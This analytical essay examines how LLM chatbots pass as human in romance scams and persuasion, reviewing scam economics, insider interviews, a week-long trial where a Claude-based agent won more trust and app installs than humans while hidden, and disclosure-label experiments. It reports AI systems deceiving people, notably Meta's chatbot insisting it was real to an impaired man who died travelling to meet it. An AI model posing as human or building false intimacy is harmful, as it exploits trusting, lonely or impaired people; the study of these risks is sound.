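| | Plausible message | Absurd message |
|---|---|---|
| Payers who reply | 90 | 40 |
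| Others who reply | 20,000 | 500 |
| Share of replies that come from payers | 0.4% | 7.4% |
| Profit if a wasted conversation costs $20 | −$220,000 | $70,000 |
| Profit if a wasted conversation costs $0.20 | $176,000 | $79,900 |

When each wasted conversation costs the fraudster $20, the absurd message is the only one that makes money, even though it drives away more than half of the people who would have paid. It also drives away the people who would have seen through the fraud later, after the fraudster had spent money talking to them. Answering everyone who replies is profitable only if the share of payers among them exceeds C ÷ (G + C), where C is the cost of a wasted conversation and G is the gain from each payer. That threshold is about 1% here.

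Herley shows that an absurd story can be profitable, but not that fraudsters chose it for that reason. He had no data on how many people reply to different messages, and fraudsters may just be copying each other's emails. Levy accepts that absurd stories filter out skeptical people but doubts that this explains most fraud, because there are far more scammers than the few most credulous people could support.

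Romance-baiting scams often start with a believable text to a "wrong number" rather than an absurd opening, and operators filter targets during the conversation. A former worker told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn the target's job, family, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few exchanges, so the team could decide whether to continue. Operators dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts.

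If an LLM can hold the conversation, each wasted reply costs the scammer much less. In the example, the plausible message earns more than the absurd one once a wasted conversation costs less than about $5, and more than twice as much at 20 cents. Herley notes that where attacks cost nothing, as with spam, attackers have little reason for restraint.

A story's absurdity would then be a less reliable warning. Stubborn doubters are also protected at present, probably without knowing it, because answering their questions takes time that a worker could spend on more promising targets. They would lose this protection if a machine could keep answering for weeks at little cost. For the same reason, it would matter less to fraudsters if volunteers known as scam-baiters wasted their time.

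The filter would probably move to a later stage of the fraud. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists take over when it is time to extract the money, and their time would still be expensive. If conversations were cheap, a fraudster would have reason to talk to almost everyone and pass only the most trusting on to the specialists.

### How scam operations use LLMs

So far, LLMs seem to assist the people who run these scams without replacing them. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers traffickers had forced into the job, and 30 held more senior or specialised roles. In one division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff found targets and built their trust, working nearly always by text and from scripts.

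From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their tone, to write in languages they did not speak and to draft replies from the chat history. Some operations were testing it for opening messages, or to let one worker chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported a scam in which an LLM handled the whole trust-building stage alone.

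Insiders said the compounds still relied on forced labour mainly because it was cheaper than paying for access to a model. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, adds that the compounds sometimes collect ransom for the same workers. Operations that don't hold people captive face different costs and may automate sooner. The researchers would have learned little about these operations because they found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts.

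Because of this mixture, the question "Am I talking to a machine?" often has no clear answer. A victim may be writing to one worker in the morning and another at night, and reading sentences that ChatGPT produced for both. If she asked whether her friend was human, a truthful "yes" would not protect her. Insiders also described short video calls in which software replaced the worker's face with the one in the profile pictures. A video call usually exposes a fully synthetic agent, but on these calls the victim would be talking to a real person.

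### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an LLM could do the trust-building stage by itself. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for a study of how people form relationships online, and told them they would be texting with two people. One partner was a human, but the other was an LLM agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days, by text only. Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished.

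At the end, participants rated both partners on trust and connection. The LLM averaged 3.78 out of 5 for overall trust, and the human partners averaged 3.31 (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. The gap in reliability, such as keeping promises, could have been chance (p = 0.076). Participants also sent the LLM 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive".

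On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) agreed when the LLM asked, and about four (18%) when the human did. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but do not name a test. Since everyone received both requests, the right test compares only the people who agreed to one and refused the other, and the paper does not report how many there were. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if the four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the LLM's, and p = 0.18 if none of them did, so the difference could easily be chance.

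The requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle game, while the LLM recommended a productivity app and, according to Greenberg, described it as a program it had written. People may be more willing to help a friend test his own work than to try a game. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests might have made participants suspicious. They could have avoided both problems by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

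The human partners also had only six hours of training and texted as part of their regular jobs at the university, whereas real scammers have months of practice and work under threat. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that, over a week, an LLM can win at least as much trust as an ordinary person who is trying to be liked, but it doesn't show that LLMs deceive better than professional criminals.

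Two features of the study's design probably made participants less suspicious than they would be of a stranger who texted them unexpectedly. They had agreed to daily contact, so the LLM never had to persuade them to keep replying in the first exchanges, when many real targets stop. The researchers had also told them that both partners were people, an assurance that fraud victims seldom get from a university.

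Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic told Greenberg that the Claude model in the trial is no longer available and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of its simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that those simulations probably include the request for money, which is much easier to recognise as fraud than a week of friendly conversation.

Some participants wondered during the week whether the LLM was human, usually because it seemed to know about everything, but nearly all of them decided it was. The LLM also made mistakes that should have shown that it was a machine. It forgot a participant's name, and it introduced itself again to someone it had already been talking to. It then apologised with lines like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today", and participants readily accepted these apologies.

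The excuse works because many people who text with several friends have mixed them up at some point. A forgotten name is therefore weak evidence of a machine, and a person would probably apologize for it too. A participant who considered each slip separately would have been fairly reasonable to dismiss it. The evidence is stronger when a partner is forgetful, knows about everything and is never in a bad mood, but noticing that combination requires keeping track of the signs as they appear. Each problem with the soldier's bags is also plausible on its own, since flights do run late and customs officers do open luggage.

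### Picking out the machine afterwards

After the week ended, the researchers told participants that one of their partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Guessing would produce a result this good about 6 times in 100,000. Yet according to Greenberg, only one participant had concluded on their own that the partner was an AI.

Gressel and colleagues consider hindsight bias the most plausible explanation: the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it was. They suggest that participants who learned that an AI had taken part went back over oddities they had overlooked or excused and saw them as signs of a machine. The researchers compare this to fraud victims, who often recognise the warning signs only after someone reveals the deception.

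Participants chose before the researchers told them which partner was the AI, so hindsight bias cannot explain why they were right, though it could explain why the answer felt obvious afterwards. The two conversations must have differed in ways that people could recognise. If both had contained the same sorts of oddity, reviewing them would have led about half of the participants to the wrong partner.

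Perhaps the cues were there all week, and people missed them only because they never seriously asked which partner might be a machine. This explanation fits the case of the tenant who texted with "Sophie" from the letting agency. It is also encouraging, because a reminder to ask would be an easy remedy.

However, some participants did wonder during the week whether a partner was an AI, and nearly all of them got it wrong. After the announcement, the others knew that one of their two partners was certainly an AI, so they only had to pick the likelier one. Those who wondered during the week also had to consider that both partners might be people, as the researchers had said. Evidence good enough for choosing between two partners may be far too weak to justify accusing one of them.

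The comparison may also have been unusually easy, because one partner was tireless, attentive and always kind, while the other was a university employee doing a job. Participants could have chosen correctly just by picking the partner who seemed too good to be true. That would help explain why they did so much better than the San Diego judges against well-disguised models.

A larger experiment could separate these explanations by asking the question in different ways. At the end of the week, before revealing anything, the researchers would randomly divide participants into groups.

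| Partners | What participants hear at the end |
|---|---|
| One human, one LLM | "Was each partner a human or an AI?", with no hint that an AI took part |
| One human, one LLM | "One of your partners was an AI. Which one?" |
| Two humans | "Was each partner a human or an AI?", with no hint that an AI took part |
| Two humans | "One of your partners was an AI. Which one?" (a false statement, which the researchers would correct afterwards) |

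Choosing between two partners is easier than judging each one separately, so raw scores from the two tasks would not be comparable. Sensitivity, or d', allows for the difference. For a choice between two, it is √2 × z(share correct), so 20 correct out of 22 gives about 1.9. If people were missing only the question, those who get the open question should show the same sensitivity, which means they would be right about 83% of the time if unbiased. If most of their accuracy came from the announcement, they should do much worse.

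The groups with two human partners would show how often people mistake a human for a machine. Participants in these groups who hear the false statement would also show how easily people find signs of a machine in an ordinary person's messages. If they confidently named a partner and gave reasons like those in the original trial, the original participants' explanations of how they spotted the LLM would be poor evidence of how they did so, even though their choices were right.

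Cowles paid even after voicing her disbelief. Gressel and colleagues' trial can't show whether people who had properly considered whether their partner was an AI would still have installed the app, because the published questionnaire covers AI partners only after the debriefing. Researchers could test this by asking one more group the open question on the third day, four days before the request to install the app.

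## Wanting the other party to be real

Charlotte Cowles, the journalist who handed over $50,000 in a shoebox, had good reason to hope her callers' story was false, whereas the woman who made a friend on a gardening forum hopes her friend is real. She enjoys the friend's messages, and if the friend turns out to be a program, she loses someone she likes. Her hope may affect how she looks for and weighs evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

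### How a wish affects judgement

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Judges in a Turing test mostly have an accuracy goal, while the gardener probably has both.

Kunda argued that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would convince an impartial observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. Their wish affects which memories and rules of thumb they use to build the case. They don't notice this, so the result feels objective to them.

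In one experiment that Kunda reviews, researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. The effect had limits, since in a related study extraverts who heard that introversion was better still rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did. Similarly, the gardener may ask herself when her friend has seemed most human and remember a joke about slugs. She could equally ask when the friend has seemed least human and remember the replies at four in the morning.

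A 1976 study comes closer to online dating. Participants watched a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They liked that person more than the other two and were more confident in their ratings of that person's character. They also paid that person more attention, so attention did not protect them from bias. In a later study, men who expected a date received only bland facts about the woman, such as her favourite foods and colours, and did not like her any more than men who expected a brief meeting. Kunda attributes this to the bland facts, which gave the men too little material to build a case for liking her. An LLM that writes long, personal messages every day gives people much more material.

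Wanting a particular answer can also affect when people stop checking. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez claimed to be testing people for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put saliva on a strip of ordinary paper that never changed colour. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, so an unchanged strip was good news. Others believed green meant they were healthy. Ditto and Lopez reported in 1992 that the second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

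Someone who reads every test result honestly can still be misled if they repeat only the tests with unwelcome results. Suppose the gardener's friend is a machine, and she has a way of checking that catches 60% of machines, as the live judges in the two-party Turing tests did. A single check would wrongly reassure her 40% of the time. If she accepts "human" at once but checks again after "machine", for up to three checks in total, she will be wrongly reassured 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The true figure would probably be lower, because similar checks on the same machine are likely to give the same result.

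People also tend to apply a lower standard of proof to conclusions they welcome, accepting them if the evidence allows it and accepting unwelcome ones only if the evidence forces them to. Hardly anything in a text conversation could force the gardener to conclude that her friend is a machine. She can attribute the late-night replies to insomnia and their speed to fast typing, and go on believing that her friend is a person.

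### Not wanting to know

The gardener could also avoid the evidence altogether. Standard economics treats information as useful only if it improves decisions, which implies that free information does no harm, apart from special cases such as bargaining. *Information Avoidance* (2017) reviews many cases in which people turn down free information anyway. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein call avoidance "active" only if the person knows that the information is available and would decline it even if it were free.

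In one of the clearest examples, Ganguly and Tasoff offered people a test for two herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious.

Avoidance can be subtler than refusing a test. In a 1967 experiment, participants could press a button to remove static from the speeches they were hearing. Smokers pressed it more when the speech denied a link between smoking and cancer than when it supported one. The gardener could similarly read her friend's affectionate messages closely and skim the odd ones.

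By Golman and colleagues' definition, the tenant who texted with "Sophie" from the letting agency was not avoiding information, because she never realised there was anything to find out. The gardener's case is less clear, because if she never suggests a phone call, she may be afraid of the answer or of offending a shy friend. Whether she searches for other uses of the friend's profile photograph would be a better test of her motives, since the search is free and the friend would never know. The search could show that the photograph was stolen, but not whether a machine writes the messages.

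Avoiding the answer isn't always irrational. Golman and colleagues count the pleasure people take in their beliefs as part of their welfare, and give the example of a lover who goes on enjoying a relationship by not looking into signs of infidelity. Suppose the gardener can run a free and decisive test, and that she enjoys the friendship fully as long as the matter stays open. The expected benefit of the test is then

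benefit = q × (L − B) + (1 − q) × R

where q is the chance that the friend is a machine, L is the harm she would avoid by finding out, B is the pleasure she would lose, and R is the relief of learning that the friend is human.

If no money or other harm is involved, L is zero. If losing the friend would also hurt as much as confirmation would please her, the test is worthwhile only while q is below one half. She would then be willing to check while her doubts were mild, but less so as they grew. If she is about to invest her savings, however, L is large and she should test however much she dreads the answer. Weeks of friendly messages raise B before anyone mentions money, so she may have got used to not checking by the time it matters most.

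### Levy's betting argument

Motivated reasoning and information avoidance both help to explain how someone can keep a pleasant belief. Levy, a philosopher, thinks that many victims of romance scams don't really believe the story at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are good at rejecting incredible claims.
2. When the stakes are high, people pay attention and act on what they really believe.
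3. Some victims repeatedly pay large sums on the strength of an incredible story, while seriously doubting it.
4. Belief in the story therefore can't explain why they pay.
5. They are better understood as betting on a fantasy that is attractive and just plausible enough to be true.

Levy supports the first premise with research into epistemic vigilance, the mental processes by which people check what others tell them. Many survey answers that suggest people believe nonsense are insincere. In one US survey, 4% of respondents said they had gargled with or drunk household cleaners to prevent COVID-19. When other researchers repeated the question with extra checks, nearly everyone who said yes turned out to be joking or careless, and some also claimed to have died of a heart attack. The few who remained had ticked the wrong box or swallowed the cleaner by accident.

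Levy supports the second premise by arguing that people seldom act on bizarre claims when they would lose something by doing so. Millions of Americans said they believed that senior Democrats ran a paedophile ring from a pizza restaurant, but only two or three did anything drastic about it. However, attention may not make people more accurate when they want a particular answer. Kunda suggested that someone who expects a mistaken belief to have serious consequences might work harder to justify it, though she noted in 1990 that nobody had seriously tested this. If she was right, a victim could think hard before every payment and become more convinced each time.

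For the third premise, Levy retells the story of Eve from Becky Holmes's book *Keanu Reeves Is Not in Love with You*. Eve's marriage had broken down, her friends lived far away, and poor health had forced her to give up her job. On a dating app she met "Michael", who said he was a soldier and soon told her he was being posted to South Sudan. He sent her a picture of a rusty box full of gold bars and asked for £5,000 to ship them to England. She didn't send it, but she did send smaller sums, including £1,200 towards his journey to join her. He then claimed someone had stolen his passport and money at Tel Aviv airport. Finally, supposed kidnappers demanded about £10,000 for his life. Eve went to the police, who showed her that the photographs of Michael were of someone else.

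It isn't clear that Eve thought Michael was probably a fraud when she paid. She reported his kidnapping, which suggests she took his existence fairly seriously. Levy infers that she had serious doubts partly because the story looks absurd, but it looks most absurd when someone tells it all at once. The third premise fits an undetected machine even less well. The claim that Keanu Reeves is in love with you is incredible, but almost everyone would assume that a friend from a forum is a person. If an LLM makes few mistakes, the ordinary belief that it is a person is enough to explain why people keep talking to it.

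### Betting on the present

Levy raises a problem for his own theory. People buy lottery tickets at terrible odds, but few spend thousands of pounds on them. A bet on Michael seems just as hopeless, and it cost Eve far more than a ticket.

Levy answers that Eve, unlike a lottery player, was betting on the present as well as the future. The player knows that she hasn't won yet, but Eve could think that a man who loved her might already be packing his bags. Levy argues that people enjoy imagining something much more when they think it may already be true, which he calls imagining "in the mode of actuality". Eve therefore got some of her reward as soon as she paid. Paying may even have strengthened the fantasy, because sending a large sum was a sign to herself that she believed in him.

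Levy considers several rival explanations. One is that the mind's defences sometimes fail, as when a distracted person clicks on a bad link, but he thinks such lapses can't explain payments over months. Other philosophers have proposed states that fall short of belief, such as an "alief", a gut reaction that conflicts with what a person believes. For example, someone may tremble on a glass floor they know is safe. Levy replies that these states affect how people act, including how nervously they cross the floor, but don't explain why they would deliberately send someone money.

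The strongest rival explanation is ordinary partial belief. Eve may have thought Michael was probably a fraud but had, say, a one in ten chance of being genuine. Levy replies that people don't put money on a claim when the stakes are high and they are fairly confident it is false. This isn't true in general, since homeowners buy fire insurance every year although they are almost certain their house won't burn down.

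Someone who simply weighed the odds would pay if

p × V > C

where p is the chance that the partner is genuine, V is what a genuine relationship would be worth to her, and C is the sum he asks for. This assumes that she would lose a genuine partner by refusing. If the relationship would be worth £30,000 to her, she could reasonably pay up to the following amounts.

| Chance that he is genuine | Most she should pay |
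|---|---|
| 50% | £15,000 |
| 20% | £6,000 |
| 5% | £1,500 |
| 0.1% | £30 |

Eve's £1,200 would make sense if Michael had just over a 4% chance of being genuine. Her refusal to send £5,000 for the gold also suggests that she was weighing the odds, though she may not have had the money. Each small payment in a series can be worth the risk even if the total is ruinous, because she can't recover what she has already paid. Levy concedes that reluctance to write off past losses may play some part. Nobody measured how likely Eve thought it was that Michael was genuine, so her payments alone can't rule out these ordinary explanations.

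Partial belief explains less well why someone would pay without checking first. If she is about to send £1,200 to a partner who has a 5% chance of being genuine, a free and decisive test would save her £1,140 on average, so she would take it if she cared only about the odds. If she knew about the test and declined it, she probably valued the fantasy for its own sake, as Levy's theory implies. Eve's story doesn't show which explanation is right, because she may not have known that she could search for a photograph.

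Levy concedes that his theory has no direct experimental support, but he proposes a test. A partner with a known probability of lying would tell a gambler that she has already won and that the money is in a box she can't yet see into. Other gamblers would bet on the turn of a card with the same chance of winning. Levy predicts that people will stake more on the box, whereas under the formula above they would stake the same amount on both.

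People tend to believe what others tell them, so the gamblers might trust the partner more than the stated probability warrants. To be convincing, the experiment needs a third group, who could bet on a card that the dealer has already placed face down without comment. If they staked as much as the people with the box, betting on a present fact would explain the result. If they staked only as much as those waiting for the card to turn, the partner's assurance would be the more likely cause.

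### Robert Epstein and Ivana

The psychologist Robert Epstein was unusually well placed to recognise a chatbot. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* notes that he co-founded the Loebner Prize, a contest in which programs try to pass as human. In 2006 he began writing to "Ivana", an attractive woman in Russia he had found online. She soon wrote to him of "very special feelings". He corresponded with her for about four months before he realised she was a program.

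In *From Russia, with Love* (2007), Epstein describes becoming "not suspicious exactly but at least concerned" after two months. Ivana never telephoned, was vague about meeting and kept repeating herself. According to the BBC's *Can a computer fool you into thinking it is human?*, he also took a long time to notice that she never really answered him directly. Yet each sign has an innocent explanation. A Russian woman with limited English, for example, might well avoid the telephone and repeat the few phrases she knew.

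The test Epstein eventually ran was easy. He told Radiolab (2011) that he put random strings of letters in his emails, and Ivana kept answering as warmly as before. Accepting the result meant losing a romance and some pride. "I felt like an incredible fool", he said, "especially given my background." *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) suggests that people reason in a more motivated way about things that matter to their self-image. If so, Epstein's expertise may have made the truth harder for him to accept.

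But his expertise may also have misled him without any wishful thinking. In 2006, most love letters on dating sites presumably came from humans, and the programs he knew from contests were easy to expose. He also chose to run the test and accepted the answer, so his hopes at most delayed his realizing the truth.

### Ashley Madison

Ashley Madison was a dating website for people who wanted affairs. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reports that the site promised men "thousands of women" in their city, although about 16 million of its 19 million US profiles belonged to men. Staff used information from existing members to create fake female "engager profiles", and wrote to customers posing as these women. JD Supra's *One Less (Regulator) Affair for AshleyMadison.com* gives the number of fake profiles as 24,414. In 2016 the operators agreed to a $1.6 million settlement, which also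 covered the site's poor data security. Fortune (2016) notes that they neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Many accounts of the case describe the women as "fembots", including Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Investigation of Ashley Madison by FTC and State AGs Ends in Settlement* (2016), but the FTC itself describes employees pretending to be women. The FTC's account is therefore poor evidence that the men mistook machines for people, although they were wrong about who was writing to them.

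The men had few warning signs. The FTC's complaint alleged that users had no way to tell real profiles from fake ones, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Ashley Madison Settles Data Security and Deception Charges* (2016). A cautious man might have wondered why so many women were writing to him. He might also have wondered why he had to pay to continue a conversation, though many honest dating sites charge for messages.

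Even a man who knew all the figures could have misjudged the risk. If every fake profile had been on the US site, fakes would have made up less than 1% of the roughly three million profiles there that did not belong to men. But the operators created the fake profiles to start conversations, so these profiles could easily have sent a much larger share of the messages that men received. The base rate that mattered was the share of fakes among the women who wrote to him, which he had no way of knowing.

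A man who acted on his suspicion would have had to give up the prospect of an affair and admit that he had wasted his money. He also had a strong reason not to ask anyone for advice, because that meant revealing what he was doing on the site. This resembles Stajano and Wilson's dishonesty principle. Wishful thinking may have kept some men paying, but it isn't needed to explain why they were initially deceived.

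### Thongbue Wongbandue

Reuters reported in August 2025 on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot created by Facebook's owner, Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He set out to visit, fell on his way to the train and died three days later.

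He had more explicit warnings than Epstein did. The chat included a notice that AI generated the messages. His wife tried to talk him out of the journey, since he no longer knew anyone in the city, and she suspected that someone was luring him there to rob him. But he wouldn't tell her whom he was going to see, so she couldn't warn him about the chatbot.

He may have disregarded the notice because accepting it would have meant losing a woman who seemed to adore him and to be waiting to meet him. But he may have missed it, forgotten it or failed to understand it, and the chatbot's own messages contradicted it. His daughter told Reuters that he probably wouldn't have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Given his impairment, his death is only weak evidence of motivated reasoning, though it is strong evidence that a chatbot's claim to be real can be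 dangerous.

### Wish or prior belief?

In all three cases, people's earlier beliefs could have had much the same effect as their wishes. Suppose an oddity, such as a reply that ignores the question, is ten times as likely from a machine as from a person. Someone who started with a 20% suspicion should now be 71% sure that the partner is a machine. Someone who started at one in a thousand should put the chance at only 1%. If the second person responds to the oddity by saying "she must be tired", they have weighed the evidence correctly, though they may seem to be making excuses for a friend.

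In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) make this objection to much of the research on political reasoning. Experimenters often show that people criticise a study more harshly when its conclusion goes against their party. But people's party loyalties are correlated with their existing beliefs about the issue, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a study that contradicts one's other information. Their second paper, *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), argues that two of the standard experimental designs can't separate the effect of party loyalty from the effect of existing beliefs.

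What people say about evidence can also differ from what they do with it. In one of Kunda's experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other readers by research linking caffeine to a disease in women. Kunda took this as a sign of motivation, partly because men who drank a lot of coffee didn't show the same resistance. But Tappin and colleagues point out that the women still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. The gardener could likewise insist to her sister that her friend is real while becoming less sure of it herself.

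The objection doesn't apply to all the evidence, because some experimenters randomly assigned what people had reason to wish for. In a study by Klein and Kunda, participants saw a man get a perfect score on a history quiz. Those who expected him to be their opponent rated his ability lower than those who expected him to be their partner, and put more of his success down to luck. The experimenters assigned these roles at random, so earlier beliefs can't explain the difference.

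Another approach is to change the order in which people learn things. Someone who reasons correctly should reach the same conclusion whichever fact comes first. If a wish distorts how people read evidence, the distortion should be greater when they form the wish before reading. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested this with proposals from US ballots. Learning which party supported a proposal had no greater effect when people learned it first, so the experiment gave no sign of partisan bias.

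The result changed when participants had to argue for a side the researchers assigned at random. When participants learned their side after reading the information, those who argued for a proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. The gap grew to nearly 12% when they learned their side beforehand. If this carries over to friendships, a sceptical relative could do harm by starting an argument, because the gardener would then search her friend's messages for points in the friend's defence.

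Researchers could combine the methods of these experiments on politics, health and quiz partners to test whether people fail to notice machines because they don't want to. Participants would chat with a partner for several days and then estimate the chance that the partner was a machine. They would then see the result from a detector that is right two times out of three, and estimate again. The correct second estimate depends only on the first one and the detector's result. Tappin and colleagues used a similar method, giving people hints of the same accuracy about political statements.

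| First estimate that the partner is a machine | After the verdict "machine" | After the verdict "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 30% | 46% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |

People often change their minds too little whatever the news, so a small change after participants are told their partner is a machine would not be enough to show a bias. To show one, participants who wanted a human partner would have to respond more fully when told the partner is human than when told it is a machine.

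The researchers could also randomly assign each participant a bonus that pays out either if the partner is human or if the partner is a machine. They would tell half of each group about the bonus before the conversation and half afterwards, and pay everyone for accurate estimates. If the bonus affected estimates more when people knew about it from the start, their earlier beliefs could not explain the difference. But wanting a few dollars is very different from wanting affection, so finding no effect would be weak evidence about lonely people.

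Before the study ends, the researchers could offer to tell all participants, for free, whether they had been talking to a machine. Anyone who declined would also give up the payment for an accurate estimate. If participants were randomly assigned to a week of warm or dull conversation, and more declined after the warm one, that would be good evidence that some people would rather not know.

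## Whether a machine persuades more when it is taken for a human

Suppose the woman from the gardening forum buys a greenhouse because her friend recommended it. If the friend is a machine, she was wrong about who advised her, but she might have bought the same greenhouse on the advice of an openly labelled chatbot. To find out what her mistake added, one would have to compare two cases in which the same machine gives the same advice:

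gain from being taken for a human = effect when people believe the speaker is human − effect when they know it is a machine

### Varying the speaker and the label separately

A study can measure how much more a machine persuades when it is taken for a human by separately varying the actual source (whether a person or an AI wrote the message) and the stated source (which of the two participants are told wrote it). This gives four groups, two of which are misled. Comparing AI-written messages with human-written ones can't measure this gain, because the messages differ in wording as well as in stated source.

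In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used this design to study how close people feel to a new acquaintance. German students answered eight personal questions and read a partner's answer after each one. Either an LLM or another student had written the partner's answers in advance, so they didn't depend on what the participant wrote. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner on a nine-point scale. The right-hand column below is calculated from the paper's published averages.

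| Who wrote the answers | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Another student | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| An LLM | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

Participants felt closer to the LLM than to the student when they thought both were human, but the AI label lowered the LLM's score by about 0.7 points, to about 3.7. The student scored 3.85 when labelled honestly, so comparing only the honestly labelled groups could hide the effects of both the writer and the label. The label's overall effect was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the label did not lower the LLM's score significantly more than the student's (p = 0.155).

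Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found a similar pattern in emotional support. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they thought an AI had written the message. According to USC (2024), the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In a live exchange, the label can also change what the machine does, even when the machine and its instructions stay the same. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Half of the players received false information about whether their partner was a human or a bot. The bots won about ten percentage points more cooperation than humans did, but lost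 that advantage when players knew they were bots. The bots learned from their partners' choices, and those whose partners knew they were bots learned to predict less cooperation.

Measuring how much more a machine persuades when it is taken for a human requires only the bottom row of the table, where a machine produces all the words and the label varies. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that an experiment that varies only the label can't estimate the effect of the actual source. The seven-day texting trial had the opposite limitation, because participants believed that both of their partners were people. Even a clear difference in compliance would not have shown that this belief made the LLM more persuasive.

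### Sales calls from an undisclosed bot

The largest known difference comes from a field experiment that predates today's chatbots. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The calls were highly structured, so neither could vary the pitch much. Bots that didn't disclose they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told before the conversation that the caller was a bot, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

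Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to these customers seeing the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its actual competence was the same.

They also varied when customers learned about the bot. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) reports that some learned at the start, some after the conversation, some only after buying, and some not at all. Late disclosure reduced the loss in sales. If knowing about the bot only made customers trust its claims less, they should have discounted those claims just as much after hearing them. The smaller loss suggests that early disclosure also stops people from listening properly. But customers who have heard the whole pitch may also have partly decided to buy and be reluctant to back out.

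Disclosing that the caller is a machine is unusually likely to have a large effect during an unwanted sales call, because many people are looking for a reason to hang up. The effect may also have shrunk since 2019. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly to the disclosure, and far more people have that experience now.

### Policy arguments and conspiracy beliefs

Experiments with written arguments have found much smaller differences. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about its origin. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to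 100 before and after reading the argument.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). Most participants believed their label (94.6% in the AI group and 89.3% in the human group), and among those who did, the gap was 1.82 points (p = 0.063). The study therefore rules out a large average effect, but a human label could still have made these messages up to about 30% more persuasive. Older participants responded less to the AI label, by about three points.

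Each person in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment read a single message. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A label might therefore matter more on a forum, where human and AI posts are mixed, than Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest.

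Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had an LLM argue for two rounds against a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief that the participant held. They told some of the 955 participants that their conversation partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. These drops did not differ significantly between the two labels.

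The label "expert" only implied that the partner was human. When people in that group later described the conversation, 45% wrote as if their partner had been human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly data favour one explanation over another, of more than 500,000 against any effect of the label or the conversational style. But this comparison drops the label, the style and four interactions all at once, so the evidence about the label alone is much weaker than a Bayes factor of that size would normally indicate.

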